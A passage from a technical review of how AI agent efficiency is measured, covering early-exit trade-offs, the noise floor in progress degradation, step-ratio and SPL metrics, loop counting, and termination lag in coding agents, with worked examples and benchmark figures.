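| Llama 8B, instruction | 17.5 / −6.9 | 1.5 / −0.3 | 6.2 / −4.7 | 6.9 / +0.6 | −1.2 / −0.5 |
| Llama 8B, checker | 23.8 / −6.9 | 20.5 / −29.2 | 28.0 / −7.8 | 34.3 / −25.5 | 29.7 / −19.8 |
| Llama 8B, both | 16.6 / −0.8 | 2.0 / +2.7 | 6.2 / −2.8 | 6.0 / +1.5 | 3.2 / +4.5 |
| Llama 70B, instruction | 5.2 / −13.7 | 8.2 / −9.7 | 10.2 / −7.7 | 2.9 / +2.6 | 2.5 / −14.4 |
| Llama 70B, checker | 5.6 / −1.8 | 13.1 / −3.5 | 14.0 / −3.9 | 8.1 / +1.3 | 10.6 / −17.4 |
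| Llama 70B, both | 2.0 / +2.9 | 6.5 / −5.0 | 8.6 / −2.9 | 1.4 / −0.3 | 2.9 / −14.4 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction | 10.9 / −4.1 | 2.0 / +4.2 | 2.9 / +1.8 | 9.7 / +2.4 | 8.2 / −4.8 |
| Mistral 7B, checker | 9.9 / −7.9 | 6.1 / −3.5 | 22.0 / −1.2 | 19.1 / +4.1 | 12.3 / −2.7 |
| Mistral 7B, both | 2.1 / −4.3 | 0.5 / +0.7 | 1.2 / +1.6 | 4.4 / +3.2 | 1.8 / +0.3 |
| Mistral 24B, instruction | 8.5 / −19.9 | −1.5 / −9.4 | 5.2 / −1.8 | 2.3 / +5.9 | 4.6 / −10.0 |
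| Mistral 24B, checker | 5.4 / −0.9 | 12.2 / −10.8 | 27.4 / −19.2 | 20.8 / −3.1 | 16.4 / −14.3 |
| Mistral 24B, both | 0.2 / +2.7 | −2.9 / −7.0 | 1.7 / −3.0 | 0.9 / +4.6 | 0.3 / −16.4 |

"Minor" fairly describes the typical change in PR, a median fall of about 3 points. Of the 60 cases, PR rose in 18, fell by less than 5 points in 20, and fell by 10 points or more in 13. On the PDDL puzzles, Llama 8B with the checker stopped after 4 steps on average, and its PR dropped from 29.9% to 4.4%. Lu and colleagues call the drops in the two game environments marginal, but Llama 70B's PR fell by between 14 and 17 points on Jericho with every method.

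The smallest drops in PR also tend to come with the fewest steps saved. Averaged over models and environments, the combined method lost 1.6 points of PR and saved 3.3 steps, the exit instruction lost 4.5 points and saved 5.6 steps, and the checker lost 8.7 points and saved 17.0 steps. Only 11 of the 60 cases saved at least a quarter of the steps while losing fewer than 5 points, and five of those 11 used Llama 70B.

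Early exit made runs longer in three cases. Mistral 24B with the exit instruction took 27.0 steps on BabyAI instead of 25.5, because it completed fewer tasks and its failed runs lasted longer than its successful ones.

Lu and colleagues also somewhat overstate the benefit. They report that almost all the methods cut redundancy by roughly 50 to 70%, but in ALFWorld, BabyAI and ScienceWorld, RS fell by 45% or more in 12 of 36 cases and rose in six.

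### Why progress degradation overstates the loss

With both methods combined, Llama 8B's average PR on ALFWorld fell by only 0.8 points, but its PD was 9.1. Llama 70B's PR rose by 2.9 points with the same combination, but its PD was still 5.8.

The gap comes from the rule that PD can't be negative. In an invented example with two tasks, the reference run reaches 100% on the first and 50% on the second, while the exit run reaches 50% and then 100%. PD is 50 points on the first task and zero on the second, so it averages 25 points even though average PR is 75% with and without early exit.

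This explanation assumes that Lu and colleagues calculated PD for each task and then averaged it. Their results fit that assumption, because PD is above zero in all 18 cases where average PR rose. It would be zero in those cases if they had compared only the averages.

Subtracting the fall in average PR from PD then gives the average size of the gains that PD left out. The next table shows this calculation for the checker on ALFWorld.

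| Model | PD | Fall in average PR | Gains left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 16.3 | 6.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama 70B | 8.7 | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.7 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| Mistral 24B | 10.8 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

The checker cannot have caused these gains, because it doesn't change the agent's prompt and can only cut a run short, which never raises PR. The gains must come from chance differences between the exit run and the reference run. Chance should also produce losses, which PD counts in full.

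### How much degradation chance alone produces

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability *p* and otherwise scores zero. It attempts the task twice, without early exit either time, and we call the first attempt the reference run. PD is 100 points if the reference run succeeds and the second run fails, and zero in every other case. If the runs are independent,

expected PD = *p*(1 − *p*).

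This is the noise floor, the PD to expect when early exit has no effect. It is 25 points for a task the agent completes half the time, 9 points for one it completes 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never completes. For a given average score, partial credit can only lower the floor. Adding tasks doesn't remove the floor, because average PD settles at the average floor rather than at zero.

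The success rate alone doesn't determine the floor. An agent with a 50% success rate might always complete the same half of the tasks, which gives a floor of zero, or it might have an even chance on every task, which gives a floor of 25 points. In the second case, early exit would appear to have destroyed half of the agent's progress.

The checker results give a lower limit for the floor, which is the PD expected between two full runs. Two full runs of the same agent are interchangeable, so on average the second gains as much over the first as it loses. Stopping the second run early can only reduce its gains. Llama 70B's early-exit runs on ALFWorld still gained 6.9 points, so the floor there is probably at least that high. Early exit would then account for at most 1.8 of the 8.7 points of PD, which equals the fall in average PR.

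Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, provide enough data to estimate the floor for coding agents. They ran each agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. For DeepSWE-preview in one set-up, the estimated share of tasks with at least one success in five attempts was 52.9%, and the share with five successes was 15.5%. For a single task, the gap between those two probabilities is

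1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ − *p*⁵ = 5*p*(1 − *p*)[1 − *p*(1 − *p*)].

The bracket is always between 0.75 and 1, so a gap of 37.4 points means the average *p*(1 − *p*) is between 7.5 and 10 points. The same calculation for Devstral-2, a stronger model, gives 5.4 to 7.2 points. Measuring PD on these agents with pass-or-fail scores would show that much degradation even without an exit rule.

*WatchPoint* (2026) compares two pairs of coding set-ups; within each pair, the set-ups are identical on the first attempt at each task. In one pair, 11.5% of 980 tasks flipped between pass and fail, and in the other, 12.7% of 820 did. About half of these flips should go each way, so the expected PD is around 6 points.

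Both comparisons used a temperature of 0, which is meant to make a model pick its most likely output every time. The study attributes the flips to the model's environment, such as a web server that starts more slowly in one run and leads the agent to take different steps. Bjarnason and colleagues also found that scores varied at temperature 0. Lu and colleagues' temperature of 0.1 therefore did not guarantee repeatable runs, although their text environments have no servers whose start times could vary.

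The noise comes from tasks at the edge of an agent's ability. When *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one coding set-up five times, 15 of 32 test points passed every time, one always failed, and the other 16 varied. Averaging hides much of this variation. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which scores agents on speeding up programs, overall scores varied between rounds by 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agent's score on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. When two averages are compared, increases on some tasks cancel decreases on others. PD discards the increases before it averages, so there is nothing to cancel the decreases.

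### Three ways to remove the noise

An evaluator can run the reference agent twice and calculate PD between the two runs. This directly estimates the floor, which is the PD that occurs even without early exit. Only PD above that floor is evidence of harm from early exit. Lu and colleagues' tables have one result for each combination and no repeated baseline.

Keeping the sign of each difference, so that gains offset losses, takes less work because the average is then the fall in average PR, which the study already reports. An evaluator can list the gains and losses separately to show how many tasks changed.

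Signed differences remove the bias, but they are still uncertain. If scores were all-or-nothing, a floor of 6.9 points on 134 tasks would give the difference between two averages a standard error of about 3 points. By that estimate, neither Llama 70B's 1.8-point loss with the checker nor its 2.9-point gain with both methods is clearly different from zero. Llama 8B's 29-point loss on BabyAI is far too large to be chance.

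Detecting small differences between agents takes many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that on their 500 tasks, with typical variation, reliably detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. ALFWorld has only 134 tasks, so it would need more runs at the same level of noise per task.

The third remedy uses only one full run. The evaluator records it, shows the checker the history after each step, and notes the first step at which the checker would have ended the run. PD is the final PR minus the PR at that step. The full and shortened runs share every step up to the exit, so random differences between runs don't affect the comparison. This works for a checker but not for an exit instruction in the prompt, because the instruction can change the whole run.

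*GainCtrl* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a stopping rule by recording 15 full attempts per task and cutting them at fixed checkpoints wherever a small predictor forecasts too little further gain. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also cuts recorded runs short, using classifiers that read the model's internal activations.

### Handing the task to a stronger model

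An early exit can be useful if another agent takes over. Lu and colleagues tested this on ALFWorld with Mistral 24B as the weaker agent and Llama 70B as the stronger one. When the checker stopped Mistral, Llama made a new plan and continued from the same state with the rest of the 40 steps. The success rate was more than 10 points higher than with Mistral alone.

Mistral with the checker completed 77 of 134 tasks by itself, and Llama 70B completed about 15 of the tasks Mistral exited early, for a combined total of roughly 92, or 69%. Llama working alone completed 76.1% within the same limit. It averaged 19.0 steps, while Mistral averaged 20.5 before Llama took over. On this evidence, the hand-over is worthwhile only if Mistral's steps are sufficiently cheaper than Llama's.

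The task counts from this experiment also show the noise. Llama rescued about 15 tasks, of which Mistral's reference run had failed seven and completed about eight. The reference run had also completed two tasks that Mistral's exit runs abandoned and Llama did not rescue, so the exit runs missed about ten tasks that the reference run completed. Yet the totals were almost equal, at 77 and 78, so the exit runs must have completed about nine tasks that the reference run failed, and the checker can't have helped with those.

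The experiment also doesn't show whether the checker handed over at good moments. Testing that would require a comparison with hand-overs at random or fixed steps. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) includes a random baseline in a related ALFWorld experiment with newer models. Its agent passes single steps, not the rest of the run, to a larger model whenever the smaller one is uncertain about its action.

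With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, the best version of this rule completed 80.8% of tasks. Passing random steps to GPT-5.2 completed 77.0%, and GPT-5.2 alone completed 78.3%. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a better model take some of the steps, rather than from choosing which ones. The same may be true of Lu and colleagues' 10-point gain.

### Later studies and newer models

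We can infer little about current agents from the exact figures in these experiments. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the study included no proprietary models. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the prompt also listed the valid actions at each step, which is help that agents often lack and which changed success rates by about 10 to 20%. If the initial experiments for choosing between strict and modest prompts used the same tasks as the final ones, the results are also somewhat optimistic. Jericho has only 20 tasks, so each one changes the success rate by 5 percentage points.

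Lu and colleagues left out web and app tasks because they expected these tasks to have simpler goals and so benefit less from early exit. That expectation now looks wrong, because Wang and colleagues found runs of more than 50 irrelevant actions on long desktop tasks.

Later studies of early stopping use newer models but measure the trade-off in other ways. Ruan and colleagues, who cite Lu and colleagues, report the share of eventual successes that their stopping rule keeps and the share of generated tokens it saves. On ALFWorld with Qwen-2.5-7B, they aimed to keep 95% of successes, and they kept 94.3% while saving 10.7% of tokens.

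*BAGEN* (2026) reports how often models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, would wrongly abort a run and how many tokens they save on failed runs. *EET* (2026) reports cost savings of 19 to 55% for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, with a loss in success rate of at most 0.2%. That loss is well within the noise on this benchmark, where Bjarnason and colleagues found that single runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

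The newest of these results come from Zhao and colleagues, who tested two small Qwen3.5 models and GPT-6-Luna. On ALFWorld, their rule saved 51 to 73% of tokens and kept 97 to 99% of the original score. On ScienceWorld, it saved 38 to 49% of tokens and kept 96 to 98% of the score. These scores count the best of up to 15 attempts at each task, so a premature stop often doesn't lower the score because a later attempt succeeds. The rule could reduce scores much more when an agent has only one attempt.

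The measures in all four studies don't require a record of when the agent reached each subgoal, so they are easier to apply to new tasks than RS. However, those based on pass-or-fail scores don't count partial progress.

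## Detours and repeated actions along the way

The redundancy steps (RS) metric does not count steps an agent wasted before reaching its last new subgoal. Researchers find those steps by either comparing the run with a reference path or searching it for loops and other moves that made no progress.

### Ratios to a reference path

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed a metric for agents that move through simulated buildings. Success weighted by path length (SPL) is

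SPL = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *S*ᵢ ℓᵢ / max(*p*ᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *S*ᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task *i* and 0 if it didn't, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and *p*ᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. A task completed by the shortest path scores 1, a task completed by a path twice as long scores 0.5, and a failed task scores 0.

For agents that click and type, researchers count steps instead of distance. A step ratio is the agent's steps divided by those of a reference solution, so a ratio of 2 means the agent took twice as many. AndroidArena, a benchmark of phone tasks, uses the inverse, called the reversed redundancy ratio, so that higher values are better.

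These ratios need a rule for failed tasks. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, leave failures out and average the step ratio over the tasks an agent solved. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, keep the failures but score them separately. Their Weighted Efficiency Score (WES) has two parts, which they report as averages over all *n* tasks:

WES⁺ = (1/*n*) Σ *r* · *t*(reference) / *t*(agent)

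WES⁻ = −(1/*n*) Σ (1 − *r*) · *t*(agent) / *S*

Here *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *t* is the number of steps, and *S* is the step budget. WES⁺ rewards short successes, while WES⁻ penalises long failures.

The next table applies these metrics to two invented agents with a budget of 50 steps.

| | Reference steps | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 5 | Solved in 6 | Solved in 5 |
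| Task 2 | 10 | Failed after 10 | Solved in 20 |
| Task 3 | 20 | Failed after 5 | Solved in 40 |
| Average step ratio, solved tasks | | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| SPL and WES⁺ | | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| WES⁻ | | −0.10 | 0 |

Agent C has the better average step ratio, although it solved only task 1, the easiest. Agent D solved that task in fewer steps (a ratio of 1.0, against 1.2 for agent C), but its average is worse because it includes two harder tasks that agent C failed. A fair comparison of path lengths therefore uses only tasks that both agents solved. That set can be small and usually leans towards easy tasks, so it is weak evidence of how either agent behaves on hard ones.

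SPL and WES⁺ avoid this problem by giving failures a score of zero, but they combine success and efficiency in one number. A score of 0.5 can mean perfect paths on half of the tasks or paths twice as long as necessary on all of them. Readers also need the success rate to distinguish these cases.

WES⁻ has a different weakness, because it improves when an agent gives up sooner. If agent C had quit tasks 2 and 3 after one step each, its WES⁻ would have risen from −0.10 to −0.01. The higher score is appropriate if the tasks were impossible, but misleading if the agent stopped prematurely.

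The score also depends on the step budget. In tests by Abhyankar and colleagues, UI-TARS-1.5 and InfantAgent both had a WES⁻ of −0.22. But UI-TARS-1.5 could take 100 steps and InfantAgent only 50, so UI-TARS-1.5's failed runs were roughly twice as long.

### How far agents exceed the reference

Abhyankar and colleagues wrote a human solution for each of the 369 desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark and compared 16 agents against these solutions. In 2025 they reported that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

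They explain such figures by dividing an agent's success rate by its WES⁺. For Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5, this is 41.4% divided by 28.2%, or 1.5. The result can be lower than the average step ratio but never higher. Suppose an agent solves two tasks, one in the reference number of steps and the other in four times as many. Its average step ratio is 2.5, but its success rate of 1 divided by its WES⁺ of 0.625 is only 1.6.

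A later version of the paper reports a higher range, 2.7 to 4.3, but the two ranges aren't comparable because the later one uses a combined score that includes the penalty for failures.

The results also depend on how steps are counted. Abhyankar and colleagues made a second reference in which several actions count as one step if a person could do them all from the same screenshot, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. This cut the average solution for spreadsheet tasks from 13.6 steps to 5.9. The figure for Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 rises from 1.5 to 2.4 against the shorter reference.

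Extra steps can add more time than a step count shows. Agent S2 sends the history of the run to the model at every step, so later steps can take three times as long as early ones. A detour near the start adds its own steps and slows the steps that follow.

Xue and colleagues tested six web agents on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. On the tasks it solved, OpenAI's Operator took 2.6 times as many steps as the human reference, while the other agents took about as many as the reference. Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to Operator exploring websites extensively, while the others committed to one approach and tended to get stuck at dead ends.

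Part of this gap could come from differences in which tasks the agents solved, the trap in the table, because four of the other agents solved only 28 to 31% of the tasks. Claude Computer Use 3.7 is a better comparison because it solved 56.3%, close to Operator's 61.3%, and a similar share of its successes were easy tasks (44%, against 38% for Operator). Its ratio was still about 1.0, so most of Operator's extra steps probably came from how it worked rather than which tasks it solved.

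The ratio also leaves out failed runs, which contain many of these agents' steps. For Operator, Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Browser Use, failed runs were nearly twice as long as successful ones, mainly because of repeated actions and unexpected pop-up windows. If they were 1.9 times as long, failed runs would account for about 55% of Operator's steps and over 80% of Browser Use's. Some of the extra length is unavoidable because the tasks agents fail tend to need more steps.

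A low ratio on hard tasks can be equally misleading. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) compared five agents with people on mock business software. Agents took 1.5 to 3.3 times as many steps as people on simple tasks but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as many on complex ones. They completed 67 to 85% of the simple tasks and 9 to 19% of the complex ones. The lower ratio therefore doesn't show that agents work more efficiently on complex tasks. If it covers only successes, it describes a small and probably easier subset of those tasks. If it also covers failures, agents that stopped early pulled it down.

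The human reference differs between these studies too. The people in UI-CUBE had never used the applications and completed only 61.2% of the complex tasks, so their runs may also contain detours. Abhyankar and colleagues instead tried to record the fewest steps a person would need. The same agent could therefore have a lower ratio against the UI-CUBE runs than against these minimal runs.

### Ratios below 1

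An agent can take fewer steps than the reference solution, for example by writing a script that replaces many clicks. Outside the operating-system tasks, Abhyankar and colleagues mostly avoided scripts in their solutions because they didn't expect a typical user to write one. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 collected the details of ten surgeons and then filled a whole spreadsheet with one scripted paste. A ratio below 1 can also mean that the evaluator accepted an unfinished run, so such runs are worth checking by hand.

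Very short runs can also offset long ones in an average. Suppose two tasks each have a reference of 10 steps, and an agent solves them in 5 and 40. Its WES⁺ is (2 + 0.25)/2 = 1.125, which is better than the score of 1 for following the reference exactly, although the agent took 45 steps instead of 20. SPL prevents this by capping each task's score at 1, which gives an average of 0.625. The average ratios of about 1.0 on Online-Mind2Web have no such cap, so they don't rule out detours on individual tasks.

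### Progress per step

Some tasks have no practical reference path. Odysseys contains 200 long web tasks, such as planning a trip across several booking sites, and Jang and colleagues don't know the smallest number of steps for each. They therefore can't use SPL. Their alternative, trajectory efficiency, is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ *s*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ,

where *s*ᵢ is the share of the task's requirements that the agent met and *n*ᵢ is the number of steps it took. Each task has about six requirements, and a language model judges whether the agent met them. The budget was 100 steps.

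| Model | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with all requirements met | Average steps | Trajectory efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.9% | 44.5% | 81.3 | 1.06% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.4% | 33.5% | 64.4 | 1.15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.4% | 10.5% | 41.7 | 1.12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8% | 31.0% | 80.4 | 0.79% |

GPT-5.4-mini scores higher than Opus 4.6 on this metric, although it fully completed less than a quarter as many tasks. The metric favours agents that do the easy part of a task and stop. An agent that meets one of six requirements in 5 steps and then quits scores 3.3%, while one that meets all six in 60 steps scores 1.7%.

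A run that meets no requirement scores zero whether it lasted 3 steps or 100, so the score does not distinguish stopping too early from continuing too long. In 6 of its 12 zero-score runs, Opus 4.6 kept gathering information until the budget ran out and never wrote the required document. In 4 of its 7 zero-score runs, GPT-5.4 wrote a detailed and correct plan but ended the run after a few steps.

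GPT-5.4's lead also depends on what counts as a step. Jang and colleagues count calls to the model, and GPT-5.4 averaged 2.03 actions per call, while Opus 4.6 always took one. At that rate, GPT-5.4 performed about 131 actions per task, compared with 81 for Opus 4.6. Counting calls suits measuring waiting time, since most of the delay comes from the model. Actions are the better unit for finding detours, and by that count Opus 4.6 would be more efficient.

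### Loops and returns to earlier states

Evaluators can use repetition to find wasted steps, even without a reference path or a list of requirements. An exact repeat is the same action in the same state, such as a second click on a button that did nothing the first time. A return is any step that leads back to an earlier state. Counting returns also detects loops in which the agent never takes the same action twice in a row.

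Both counts depend on which states are treated as the same. On a phone, prices and view counts change by themselves, so a comparison of raw screens would miss many returns to an earlier screen. For GraceBench, Zhang and colleagues ignored this changing text when they matched screens, but treated screens as different if a difference in the selected tab, the scroll position or an open dialog mattered to the task.

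Their loop burden rate (LBR) measures how much of a run goes into loops:

LBR = steps inside loops / all steps, counted only over runs that contain a loop.

Waiting steps count because they use the budget, but the final "complete" action doesn't. With detailed instructions, LBR ranged from 38.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 74.1% for Qwen3.8-27B among the eleven models tested.

Because LBR leaves out runs without loops, it doesn't measure how common loops are. Suppose two agents take 15 steps in every run. The first loops in 10 of 100 runs and spends 9 steps in the loop each time. Its LBR is 60%, but loops take up only 6% of all its steps. The second loops for 6 steps in every run, so it has a lower LBR, 40%, although it wastes far more steps. A report that gives LBR should therefore also give the share of runs that contain a loop.

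In GraceBench, that share was 65% for failed runs, whether the instructions were detailed or concise. For successful runs, it was 21% with detailed instructions and 27% with concise ones. Loops could cause failures by using up the 15 actions allowed per task, but agents that are already stuck may also start to loop, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Of the 1,294 successful runs, 51.2% contained a loop or a deviation (a step that leaves the valid routes to the goal). In 126 of them, the agent looped without ever leaving a valid route, so measuring deviations alone would have missed these repeated steps.

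Models generated the labels behind these results, and people checked a sample of 3,487 steps. Agreement between models and people was 0.87 for loops and 0.80 for deviations, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Moves that no reasonable strategy would make

A reference path can be unfair to an agent that has to search. If a file could be in any of ten folders, a person who knows the right one needs a single step, while a sensible agent may need ten. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead judge each move by what the agent had discovered by that point. They count a move as an error only if no reasonable strategy would have produced it.

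Their agents move around a grid and learn about a cell only by entering it. Some cells contain tasks, and the agent may have to complete other tasks before it can do these. At every step, the software lists the target cells worth heading for. These are the unvisited cells the agent knows it can reach and the cells with discovered tasks that are ready to complete. Once the final goal is ready to complete, its cell becomes the only target.

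Entering a new cell or completing a task is never an error. Any other move is an error if it doesn't bring the agent closer to any target. This rule can miss redundant steps when there are several targets. In a corridor with unexplored cells at both ends, every move brings the agent closer to one end, so the agent could walk back and forth forever without making a counted error.

Park and colleagues therefore add a stale score, which covers the moves since the agent last made progress:

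*S* = *c* + *e* + *n*, with *c* = |*E*| − |*V*| + 1.

*V* is the set of cells the agent has visited, and *E* is the set of links it has used between them, so *c* counts closed loops. *e* counts every crossing of a link beyond the second, and *n* counts every visit to a cell beyond the second. When there are several targets, a move that raises *S* is an error even if it leads towards one of them. In the corridor, an agent that steps back and forth between two cells can cross the link twice without penalty, because backtracking once is often sensible, but every later crossing is an error.

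The software counts a mistake as an exploration error if the agent needed to find new cells, and as an exploitation error if it needed to use a task it had already found. If either would have helped, the mistake counts as both. Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates, while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate accounted for under 1%. The 95% figure partly reflects the design of the test, since an agent can't complete a task it never finds.

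Park and colleagues removed many of these errors with a simple change to the software around the model. When they gave GPT-4.1 an organised record of the map and its tasks, its exploration error rate fell from 29.7% to 5.3% and its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. The average length of its successful runs also fell, from 93 steps to 66. Much of the repetition had apparently happened because the model lost track of where it had been.

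The metric uses a narrow definition of error, so it misses milder waste. An agent that visits every new cell in a poor order makes no errors, however long it takes. Error rates for different agents also aren't directly comparable, because each rate is a share of the steps that required exploration or exploitation, and the number of those steps depends on the agent's path. Applying the method to a website or a codebase would require a map of its states and a way to tell which ones are worth visiting, both of which the grid already provides.

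### Repetition that helps

Repeating an action can be the right choice, such as reloading a page that failed to load or rerunning a test after an edit. Operator, the agent with the highest step ratio on Online-Mind2Web, routinely rechecked the task's requirements and corrected missing or wrong filters. Xue and colleagues list this among the reasons for its high success rate, so some of its extra steps were useful, even though a step ratio counts them all as waste.

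*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) gives labelling rules meant to separate exploratory steps from "noisy" ones. It classes a failed command as exploratory if it reveals something useful, such as a missing tool or a wrong path, and the agent adapts. Further attempts at a ruled-out approach are noisy if nothing meaningful has changed. An extra check is exploratory if it differs meaningfully from earlier ones and addresses an unresolved risk. Unlike counting repeated actions, applying these rules requires judging what the agent learned.

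When results are noisy, repeating an identical action can provide new information. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five language models a fixed number of simulated laboratory measurements. A high reading could reflect a good candidate or chance, so the models had to divide their measurements between testing new candidates and re-testing promising ones. Three used most of their measurements on re-tests. On one of the test sets, another model made the opposite mistake and trusted single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy.

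The model that trusted single readings would have ranked as the least wasteful by a count of repeats. Karim and Keon gave the models that re-tested too much a list of untried candidates, a remedy similar to the one that helped GPT-4.1 on the grid. The list reduced their re-testing and, on real protein data, helped two of them choose much better.

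## Work done after the goal is already reached

Coding agents also re-test their code heavily, often when it is already correct. Redundancy steps don't include this overrun, the work done after the goal is reached, and a step ratio combines it with detours on the way to the goal. To measure overrun separately, an evaluator has to find the step at which the agent first met the goal. Agents in simulated houses can also overrun, by drifting away from a goal they have reached, but overrun is easier to study in coding tasks because an evaluator can save every version of the code and test it later.

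### Termination lag

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, studied this in agents that repair real software issues. The agent submits a patch, the set of changes it made to the code, and the benchmark's official tests determine whether the patch is correct. The agent never sees these tests.

After every step, a program between the agent and the model saves the current patch. Once the run is over, the evaluator runs the hidden tests on each distinct patch. The earliest step whose patch passes is *F*, the time to first correct patch. If the run ends after step *S*, the termination lag (TL) and the normalised termination lag (NTL) are

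TL = *S* − *F* and NTL = (*S* − *F*)/*S*.

NTL is the share of the run that comes after the first correct patch. The tests run after the agent has finished, so their results can't influence it.

Here is an invented run:

| Steps | What the agent does | Patch | Hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | Reads the code | None | – |
| 12–17 | Makes a first edit and tests it | A | Fail |
| 18–27 | Corrects the edit and runs more tests | B | Pass |
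| 28–30 | Tidies the code and breaks it | C | Fail |
| 31–40 | Restores the earlier version, checks it and stops | B | Pass |

The run has only three distinct patches, so the evaluator needs three rounds of testing, not 40. *F* is 18 and *S* is 40, so the lag is 22 steps and the normalised lag is 55%. The code was broken during three of those 22 steps. Counting from step 31, when the code became correct for good, would give a lag of 9 steps.

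If the agent had stopped at step 30, it would have submitted patch C and failed. Cim and colleagues calculate their median lags only from runs that end with a correct patch, so they would have excluded this run, even though it shows the worst that can happen during the lag.

### How long agents kept going

Most experiments used the OpenHands framework. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, attempted the 500 Python issues in SWE-bench Verified and the 300 issues in SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna attempted only Verified. Seed-OSS attempted the harder SWE-bench Pro, where it solved too few tasks for reliable figures. Cim and colleagues also tested Qwen3-Coder in a second framework, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the agent only a command line.

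| Model and task set | First correct patch (median step) | Median lag (steps) | Median normalised lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified, mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 12 | 37% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verified | 9 | 10 | 54% |
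| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% |

The 9 for GPT-6 Luna also includes runs that later lost the correct patch.

The normalised lag makes fast agents look worse. Haiku 5.5 took fewer extra steps than Qwen3-Coder on Verified (10 against 16), but its normalised lag is much higher because it found the fix so early. If one agent reaches its fix at step 10 and another at step 40, and each then spends 10 steps on checks, their normalised lags are 50% and 20%. The plain lag better measures how much an agent does after a fix, while the normalised lag better measures how much of a successful run an earlier stop could save.

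Those savings apply only to successful runs. In OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the Verified tasks, and its median run over all tasks lasted 53 steps. If the medians are close to the averages, stopping every successful run at its first correct patch would save about 7 steps per task, or 13% of all steps, not 35%. The share of cost saved is probably somewhat higher, because the model processes a longer history at later steps. For Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, the history grew by a median of 28 to 78% between the first correct patch and the end of the run.

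Cim and colleagues ran each task once, so their figures don't show how much the lag varies when an agent repeats a task. The difference between 35% and 37% may well be due to chance. Laguna-XS.2's lag of 57 steps on Verified is far outside that range, although it had a budget of 250 steps, compared with 100 for Qwen3-Coder. Between 1% and 4% of the solved runs ended at a limit, so the agent didn't end those runs itself.

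### What happened during the lag

The next table shows how agents used the steps after their first correct patch and what happened to that patch. The step shares cover solved runs, while the other rows cover all runs that reached a correct patch.

| | Qwen3-Coder, Verified | Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | Laguna-XS.2, Verified | Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | GPT-6 Luna, Verified | Seed-OSS, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
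| First edit already correct | 82% | 66% | 70% | 48% | 80% | 38% |
| Steps spent verifying | 63% | 62% | 59% | 48% | 55% | 50% |
| Steps spent exploring | 21% | 15% | 29% | 29% | 22% | 22% |
| Steps spent editing the source | 2% | 5% | 4% | 6% | 5% | 19% |
| Patch stayed correct | 96% | 82% | 84% | 61% | 88% | 79% |
| Patch broke, then repaired | 3% | 10% | 11% | 31% | 8% | 17% |
| Patch broke, run ended unsolved | 1% | 8% | 5% | 8% | 4% | 4% |

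Verification (running tests, writing new ones or building the project) takes up 48 to 63% of the lag. Exploration includes reading files and reviewing the changes. Few steps edit the source code, but these edits can break a correct patch. Laguna-XS.2 did so in 39% of the Multilingual runs where it had reached one, though it usually repaired the patch afterwards.

In the 1 to 8% of runs that ended unsolved, stopping at the first correct patch would have solved the task and avoided the extra steps. Based on the shares in the table, always stopping there would have raised Qwen3-Coder's success rate by about 0.4 percentage points on Verified and 1.9 on Multilingual, and Laguna-XS.2's by about 2.9 and 4.2 points.

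### Correct code lost during a run

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16,758 runs, by seven models in three frameworks, with the reference patch for each task. In one framework, SWE-agent, 914 failed runs on SWE-bench Verified had edited the right functions but ended with a wrong patch. The researchers used a set of rules to class 39.7% of these as "coherence collapse", in which the agent reaches the right code and then overwrites or abandons its own progress.

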